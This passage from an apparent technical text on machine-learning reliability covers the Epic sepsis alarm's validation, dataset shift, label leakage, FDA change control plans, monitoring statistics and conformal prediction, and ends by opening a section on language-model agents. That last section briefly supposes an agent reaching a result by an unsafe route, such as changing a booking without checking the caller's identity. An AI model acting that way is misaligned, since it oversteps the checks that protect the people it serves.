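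A statistician interested in average harm gives little weight to a rare violation that has injured nobody, but a safety engineer sees a car that has failed a requirement that protects children, and a low crash rate elsewhere does not compensate for that failure. Statistics also support the engineer's view, because a fleet that adds tens of millions of miles a quarter will meet many more buses, and a child will sometimes step out.

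Miles are a poor unit for checking such a requirement, but the zero-failure rule works just as well per encounter. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes a stopped bus at most once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. A developer can stage these on a test track and in simulation, with different bus designs, road layouts, light and traffic. The result would apply only to situations like those staged, and repeated runs of one scene would not count as independent. But a developer could repeat the tests for every release, including the one meant to fix the fault, before cars use it on public roads.

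## A hospital sepsis alarm in changing wards

Waymo runs its own cars, writes their software and collects their crash data, whereas a hospital often buys a prediction model from a company that built it without data on the hospital's patients. Hundreds of US hospitals installed one such model, the Epic Sepsis Model, as a finished product. It is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses.

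The alarm's maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records, the software in which hospitals store measurements, orders and notes. According to a 2021 report in Healthcare Innovation, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records. Epic built the alarm using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from the patient's record and converts the sum into a risk score from 0 to 100. The weights were the same in every hospital. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Each hospital chooses the threshold, and Epic suggested a value from 5 to 8.

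### The validation at Michigan

External validation tests a finished model on patients from an organisation that supplied none of its training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

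The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of at least 0.76 in its information sheet. The samples were too large for chance to explain the gap.

At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. These included 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. The other 6,128 alerts were false and affected 17% of the patients without sepsis. The remaining 83% of these patients triggered no alert, which is the model's specificity.

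Of the 843 patients, 660 received antibiotics in good time anyway, so they would have gained little from the alert. The other 183 are the best measure of what the alarm could have added. About 680 more patients received late treatment and no alert, so the model flagged roughly a fifth of all the patients treated late. To reach each of the 183, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 38 hospitalisations.

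### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

A hospital with fewer sepsis patients would get even less from the same model. If π is the prevalence (the share of patients with sepsis), s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alerts that are right is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

The table applies Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% to 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
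|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 231 | 1,581 | 13% |
| 2% | 200 | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |

Staff at the second hospital receive almost as many alerts as staff at the first, but they have to check 26 patients, rather than eight, to find one with sepsis. The model ranks patients equally well in both hospitals. This is pure label shift, and anyone who knows a hospital's sepsis rate can calculate its effect before installing the alarm. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals because their patients have different illnesses.

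### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. Epic also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

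The argument about thresholds is reasonable for false alerts, since some staff can handle more of them than others. But at Michigan's threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model missed two-thirds of the cases, and it would have missed more at a higher threshold. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which is calculated by comparing patients' scores directly.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two groups measured different things. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team required clinical signs of infection or inflammation together with failing organs. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered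 billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Both AUC figures can therefore be sound estimates. In engineering terms, Epic had verified the model against the requirement "predict when clinicians will treat and bill for sepsis". Hospitals needed a warning before clinicians recognised sepsis, and the Michigan study was closer to validating the model for that purpose.

### The shutdown of April 2020

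Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported too many of them. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the excess alerts to a change in the patients that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. On this account, the hospital had experienced concept shift, because a fever that had pointed to a bacterial infection could now come from a virus.

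Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of inpatients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer inpatients, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. If the only change had been that patients without alerts went home, the share would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker or had different illnesses.

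The study did not measure accuracy, and many COVID-19 patients did deteriorate, so the count does not show how many of these alerts were wrong. Earlier work cited in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as other patients, although it produced very different numbers of alerts. The fixed threshold may therefore have been a bigger problem than the ranking. If every patient's score rises by five points, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but many more patients cross the alert threshold.

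Michigan's nurses acted as the runtime monitor. An automatic count of patients with alerts could have done part of this monitoring without using any diagnoses. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case and reached 15% in the third week of the outbreak.

### How clinical practice shifts the data

Hospital data also shift for more ordinary reasons than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues group these into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour, and give evidence for each in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*.

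Changes in technology can make a model less accurate even when the patients stay the same. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed the software that recorded patients' measurements. When the United States adopted a new edition of its diagnostic codes, the recorded frequency jumped or fell by more than 20% for one in six categories of illness. Accuracy can also fall when the patients change, as with a model for rheumatoid arthritis whose AUC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public hospital.

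Staff behaviour is harder to track, because a medical record describes what staff do as well as how patients are. After the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model trained on billing codes would in effect have learned from a different disease before and after the change. Another study found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful for prediction than the result. If a hospital starts ordering a test for every new patient, the order no longer shows that a doctor is worried, and a model that relies on such orders may overestimate everyone's risk.

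A laboratory manager or a billing department makes these changes for good reasons, without editing the model and perhaps without knowing that an alarm depends on the old arrangement. Engineers handle such dependencies by listing a component's inputs and reviewing any planned change to them. Finlayson and colleagues similarly propose a committee that hears about changes in advance, runs models in new settings before staff see the scores, and gives clinicians an easy way to report strange behaviour.

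### Predictions that follow the doctor

The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score passes the alarm threshold at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. An ordinary evaluation would count this as 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted.

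Kamran and colleagues measured its effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and compared three cut-offs. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness.

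| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Most of the model's apparent performance therefore came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, and before then it did no better than chance.

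Leakage accounts for only part of the drop. The record also contains less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. The researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded scores after the first sign of treatment. Epic's model fell by 0.15, which suggests that it relied more on orders. The method may also have slightly understated performance, because patients whom doctors treated within an hour had little time to reach a high score, while patients who never needed treatment could reach one at any point in a long stay.

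### Alarms that change the outcomes they predict

A successful alarm creates the opposite problem, because when an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks false in the records. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes. The alarm flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 60% and 30% of its alerts are correct. If staff respond to every alert and early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60, the records will show 70 cases of sepsis, of which the alarm flagged 30. Its measured sensitivity will fall to 43%, and only 15% of its alerts will appear correct.

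*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model becomes more successful. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model would also underestimate the danger to the patients it used to flag. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give an unbiased estimate, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. Developers ideally train these on data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, they have to adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

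Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Many definitions of sepsis count a laboratory culture and a course of antibiotics as evidence of infection, so a false alarm can become a recorded case if it prompts a cautious doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this may have inflated their results. Which of the two biases is larger cannot be determined from hospital records alone. A silent test, in which nobody sees the scores, avoids both biases.

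### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommends training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use.

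Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | Share of alerts that are right | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
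| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

On the same patients, the new model did better at every site than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, so the revision largely fixed the label leakage.

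The differences between sites support Epic's advice to tune locally, since no single threshold would have suited all four. A larger share of alerts were correct at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half as high, so prevalence does not explain the pattern. MetroHealth's share was higher because only 4% of its patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with 17% at Michigan. More of MetroHealth's cases also began in the emergency department, where sepsis seems to be easier to predict.

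The new model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that time, and the study excluded them. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent test of a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition used for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that didn't lead to admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only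 0.75. Including many patients at obviously low risk raises an AUC because they are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

In that test, excluding scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the Sepsis-3 figure, but excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. At the threshold with the best balance of errors, the model caught 82% of cases, 11% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning came 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Even that warning may be late, because in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who reviewed descriptions of real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before that onset.

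In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version without local tuning in 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. They then tested, for every hour of each stay, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to the question a nurse faces when an alert appears. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

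Dutta and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.84 when they assessed individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon. Local training may account for some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour and averaged the results, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the model's score.

### Workflow, ownership and shutdown

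A statistician who knew how Epic had built the original model could have foreseen many of these problems before any hospital used it. Three health systems are a small sample of American hospitals, and billing codes are a poor substitute for a diagnosis. Simple arithmetic would have shown that a smaller share of alerts is correct where sepsis is rarer, and checking which inputs came before the doctor's decision would have exposed the leakage. A statistician could not have predicted the pandemic, but would have expected the model's performance to change when its patients changed.

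Other problems appear only when someone examines how the alarm is used on a ward. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute a patient's alerts to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hourly AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alerts, and muting after these also silences the later, correct alerts. Muting didn't change the model's scores, so no test of the model alone would have revealed the problem.

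A good workflow can also make a weak predictor useful. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports that Epic's alarm led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes in a randomised study in MetroHealth's emergency department. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians. Elsewhere the evidence of benefit is weaker. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital, but Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who are looking harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survive.

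It was also unclear who was responsible for what. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that organisations need to validate and tune the model before deployment. That makes the hospital responsible for deciding whether to accept the product, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. A safety case would have had to specify who tests the model on local patients, who chooses the alert threshold and who acts when the alert rate doubles.

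At Michigan, a committee in charge of clinical AI had the authority to stop the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues think any hospital that uses such alerts has a duty to be able to assess and disable them quickly. Stopping an alarm is safe only if staff can manage without it. In the 2021 validation, about two-thirds of Michigan's sepsis patients had received timely antibiotics without the alarm. But hospitals can come to depend more on an alarm over time. When the four health systems changed to the new version, researchers wanted to run both models silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals relied too much on the alerts to turn them off.

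Someone also needs to be responsible for replacing a model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

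## US rules for medical models that change after approval

The sepsis alarm's weights stayed the same while the wards where it was used changed. A model that isn't updated may lose accuracy as scanners, patients and treatments change, and retraining it on recent data can fix this. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices, including diagnostic software, may go on sale, and it bases each decision on evidence about a particular version. A retrained model may be more accurate, but it is no longer the product the FDA reviewed, and Google's experiments showed that two training runs can produce models with equal test scores that behave differently.

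Aviation's draft standard covers only frozen models, so it avoids the problem of models that change after approval. US device law generally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, so a change that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission.

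### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The first part, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and the device must keep its intended use. Changes may include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from other makes of scanner, or improving performance for a group of patients for whom there was too little data at first. The manufacturer also states how often updates will occur, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

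The second part, the modification protocol, covers four activities:

1. **Data management.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
2. **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift.
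3. **Performance evaluation.** It fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.
4. **Update procedures.** It describes how it will install the update, tell users about changes in performance and monitor the device afterwards.

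A table links each change to the methods that support it. A device manufacturer can therefore trace every retraining to a stated purpose and a test, even though aviation engineers cannot trace a network's individual weights to requirements.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect. For example, retraining for a new scanner and retraining for children might each be safe alone, but a model retrained for both might do worse on adults.

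The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity still within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analyser | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
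| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for one group of patients at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung, even with equal accuracy |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan included the change, but the manufacturer could not use the reference standard (the method of deciding the right answer) named in its protocol. The replacement standard might have been better, but the FDA had not agreed to it. Although the guidance is only advisory, an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

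### Preventing a slow decline

A plan has to prevent a series of acceptable updates from adding up to an unacceptable change. Manufacturers often test an update for non-inferiority, meaning that it is not worse than the old version by more than a stated margin. If the margin is 3 percentage points of sensitivity and the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test. FDA therefore recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version.

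Ruling out a smaller drop in sensitivity takes more test patients. If a model's true sensitivity is still 90% after an update, showing with 95% confidence and 80% power that it has not fallen by 5 points takes about 220 patients with the disease. Ruling out a 2-point drop takes about 1,400. A company can save money by reusing the same test patients for every update, but each reuse makes the test less independent. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this loss of independence but does not set a limit on reuse.

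Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through such an update. The FDA had authorised its plan together with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before releasing the new version, the developers also had to show that it was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

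The fixed overall targets prevent overall performance from declining gradually across versions. The subgroup comparison is a weaker safeguard because it is made against the previous version. If later updates follow the same rule, performance in a small subgroup could fall a little each time, and tests have the least power to detect a loss in small subgroups.

### How many devices have plans

According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of FDA-authorised devices that use AI grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. Most have no change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 28 (16.7%) had plans, including 15 in radiology. The makers of the other 140 can make minor changes under their own quality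 procedures, but a significant retraining would generally need a new submission.

In the same study, only 73 of the 168 public summaries (43.5%) reported the test patients' sex, and 26 (15.5%) reported their race or ethnicity. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain. But a hospital often cannot tell from the public record whether its own patients resemble the test population, and so cannot judge how far the published error rate applies to them.

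### Policy on monitoring in late 2026

The FDA issued its final guidance on change control plans on 4 December 2024. It published a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

Guidance on the rest of a device's life is less advanced. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft on managing AI devices from design to use. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the draft's recommendations on risk assessment, data management, performance validation and monitoring plans to detect data drift after release. The FDA put the draft on its second-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. In April 2026, MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the agency was still working through comments, after staff cuts that had affected its AI experts. *FDA to prioritize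 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, so the guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

In September 2025 the FDA asked companies and hospitals how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many of these devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked which measures people use, where the data come from and what size of decline prompts action. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request proposed no policy, and its questions suggest that the FDA did not yet have a standard method to recommend.

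*Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that current guidance does not specify how to quantify safety over time. Manufacturers with a plan must set acceptance criteria for each update, but the guidance covers monitoring between updates mostly through a list of questions. One is whether there is a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance "and, if not, why is it not necessary?" The paper suggests that regulators set limits on measures such as cumulative regret, the total harm from following the model's advice instead of the best available alternative. Such limits would give regulators a clear point at which to act, but calculating regret requires estimating what would have happened under the alternative.

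The policy is still developing. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes monitoring after release among its topics (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has since released draft legislation that would give the agency new powers over AI.

### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a device had an error rate p₀ when the FDA authorised it, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the rate has risen to p₁. In a one-sided 5% test, the chance of a false alarm is 5% if nothing has changed. With 80% power, the test detects a real rise to p₁ four times out of five. The number of labelled cases needed is approximately

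n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The table starts from an error rate of 1% and assumes that a hospital confirms the right answer for 50 cases a week.

| Error rate rises to | Labelled cases needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 | 5 weeks |
| 2% | 790 | 16 weeks |
| 1.5% | 2,800 | 13 months |
| 1.2% | 16,000 | 6 years |

The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so small declines take far longer to detect than large ones. A single hospital can notice a tripled error rate within weeks but could miss a rise of a fifth for years. A manufacturer that pools results from 100 hospitals would have 16,000 cases in a little over three weeks, though pooling can hide a serious decline at one hospital.

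The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when error counts are small. In 240 cases, the hospital would expect 2.4 errors at the old rate and 7.2 at the tripled rate. If it raises the alarm at six errors, an exact calculation gives a 3.5% chance of a false alarm and a 73% chance of detecting the rise. The hospital needs about 260 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The relevant cases may also be uncommon. Only patients who have a disease can be used to measure how often a model misses it. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 240 of them means following up 4,800 people.

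Monitoring also requires repeated tests, which multiply false alarms. A hospital that runs a fresh 5% test every five weeks has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Factory engineers have long handled this with a running total, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, each error adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 to the total and each correct answer subtracts ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.02, but the total never falls below zero. If the alarm level is 4, four errors close together set it off. An unchanged device triggers a false alarm roughly once in 10,000 cases, while a device whose error rate has tripled triggers the alarm after about 270 cases on average. The chart needs about as many cases as the single test to detect the rise, but produces far fewer false alarms over time.

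### Late and missing labels

These calculations assume that someone soon learns the right answer. For many diagnoses, that answer comes from a biopsy, a specialist panel or the later course of the disease. If answers take six months to arrive, a hospital that needs five weeks of cases to notice a tripled error rate will notice it after about seven months. It will have used the worse model on every patient in the meantime.

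Some labels are never collected, and the device's own output can determine which ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer. The model flags 500 people, including 90 of those with cancer, and only flagged people get a biopsy. The hospital will record 90 cancers, all of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is actually 90%. If the model deteriorates and flags only 70 of the 100, its sensitivity will still appear to be 100%. To find the missed cancers, the hospital has to follow up some of the people the model didn't flag. At the original sensitivity, only one in 950 of them has cancer, so even a large random sample would find very few.

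A newer idea is to have a language model grade a device's answers, which gives immediate labels at low cost. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that if developers choose updates by keeping the version this "judge" scores highest, they may select for the judge's mistakes. When scores fall, either the device or the judge may have changed. The paper finds that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these judges, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of every update a judge selects. It acknowledges that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints and that its proposals still need testing.

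### Changes in inputs and changes in error

Because labels arrive slowly, many monitors track the inputs instead, which takes much less data. If half of a clinic's patients were women and the share rises to 80%, the same test can detect the change after about 15 patients. But if the model's error rate is 1% for both women and men, the shift doesn't change its overall accuracy. A new scanner may likewise alter every pixel slightly without changing a diagnosis. In a large hospital, a sensitive input monitor will detect many harmless changes, and staff may learn to ignore it.

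Concept shift is more dangerous because a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect it. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, for example, the correct diagnosis for a scan can change even though the scans look the same as before.

A manufacturer that has measured error rates by age, scanner and type of patient can estimate whether a change in the mix of inputs affects accuracy. Without those figures, an alarm about changed inputs is best used to prompt quick collection of labels from the affected group. The alarm does not measure harm, and its absence is not evidence that accuracy has held.

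### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty about each case. Instead of one diagnosis, the device gives a set of possible diagnoses, built so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method works with any model:

1. The developers take n labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases.
2. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
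3. They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, the device lists every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the 90th lowest score is 0.60. The device then lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 40%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for fibrosis, 20% for pneumonia and 10% for something else gets a set containing only fibrosis. If the probabilities are 48%, 42% and 10%, the set contains both fibrosis and pneumonia, and a doctor can see that further tests are necessary.

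The 90% comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

This hit rate is an average over patients. If the sets are right for 95% of patients with a common form of a disease and 45% of those with a rare form, and one patient in ten has the rare form, the overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If the device moves to a specialist clinic where half of the patients have the rare form, the rate falls to 70%. The new patients' scores tend to be higher than the calibration scores, so a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among them. Reweighting the calibration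 cases can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs, but developers rarely know the change exactly.

### What the adaptive version restores

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption that the data come from one distribution. Their method adjusts the sets after every case. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and let αₜ be the miss rate that the device aims for with patient t. After each patient, the device updates it by

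αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right diagnosis and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes them slightly smaller. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the adjustments balance when the miss rate is 10%.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the device lists every possible diagnosis and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T patients is γ times the difference between the expected number of misses, αT, and the actual number. Because that change is bounded, the difference between the actual miss rate and α can be at most

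(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

whatever the data do. When α and α₁ are both 10% and γ is 0.005, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 points after 10,000. At 50 patients a week, 10,000 patients take nearly four years. With γ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 points after only 1,000 patients, but three misses in a row are enough to make the device list every diagnosis. In a 2024 follow-up, Gibbs and Candès addressed this trade-off by running several step sizes at once and favouring those that had recently worked best.

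A long-run average does not protect each patient. After a sudden change, the device with the smaller step size could miss 23 patients in a row before its sets grew to include every diagnosis, then make up for those misses with overly cautious sets for later patients. The misses could all fall on patients with the rare form of the disease. Even a device that listed every diagnosis for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth would achieve exactly 90%, though its sets would be useless for diagnosis.

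The adaptive method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility and election-night forecasts, where the answers arrive within days or hours. If a hospital takes six months to confirm diagnoses, the device will keep using outdated prediction sets for that long. If only some patients get a confirmed diagnosis, the guarantee covers only those patients.

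A device that adjusted its own sets in this way would also be changing after authorisation. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer would probably have to describe this as an automatic modification, and the agency suggests defining boundaries for such modifications in advance. One boundary could limit how small the sets can get after a run of correct answers. Another could require the device to stop giving advice when the sets are too large to help a doctor choose.

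## Language-model agents: reliability without a fixed set of inputs

A medical device has an intended use, which a predetermined change control plan is not allowed to change, but a large language model has no single intended use. It is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, and the same model can summarise a patient's notes in one company's product and rebook flights in another's. An agent is a language model connected by software to tools, such as a database or a booking system. The software carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results to it. An agent can therefore change records or spend money by mistake, as well as misinform someone.

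### One model, many uses

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition does not transfer directly to agents. The definition requires a clear meaning of failure, an operational profile and a bounded set of operating conditions, and agents have none of these. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, for example by changing a booking without checking the caller's identity. It can also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, while the software and data around it keep changing.

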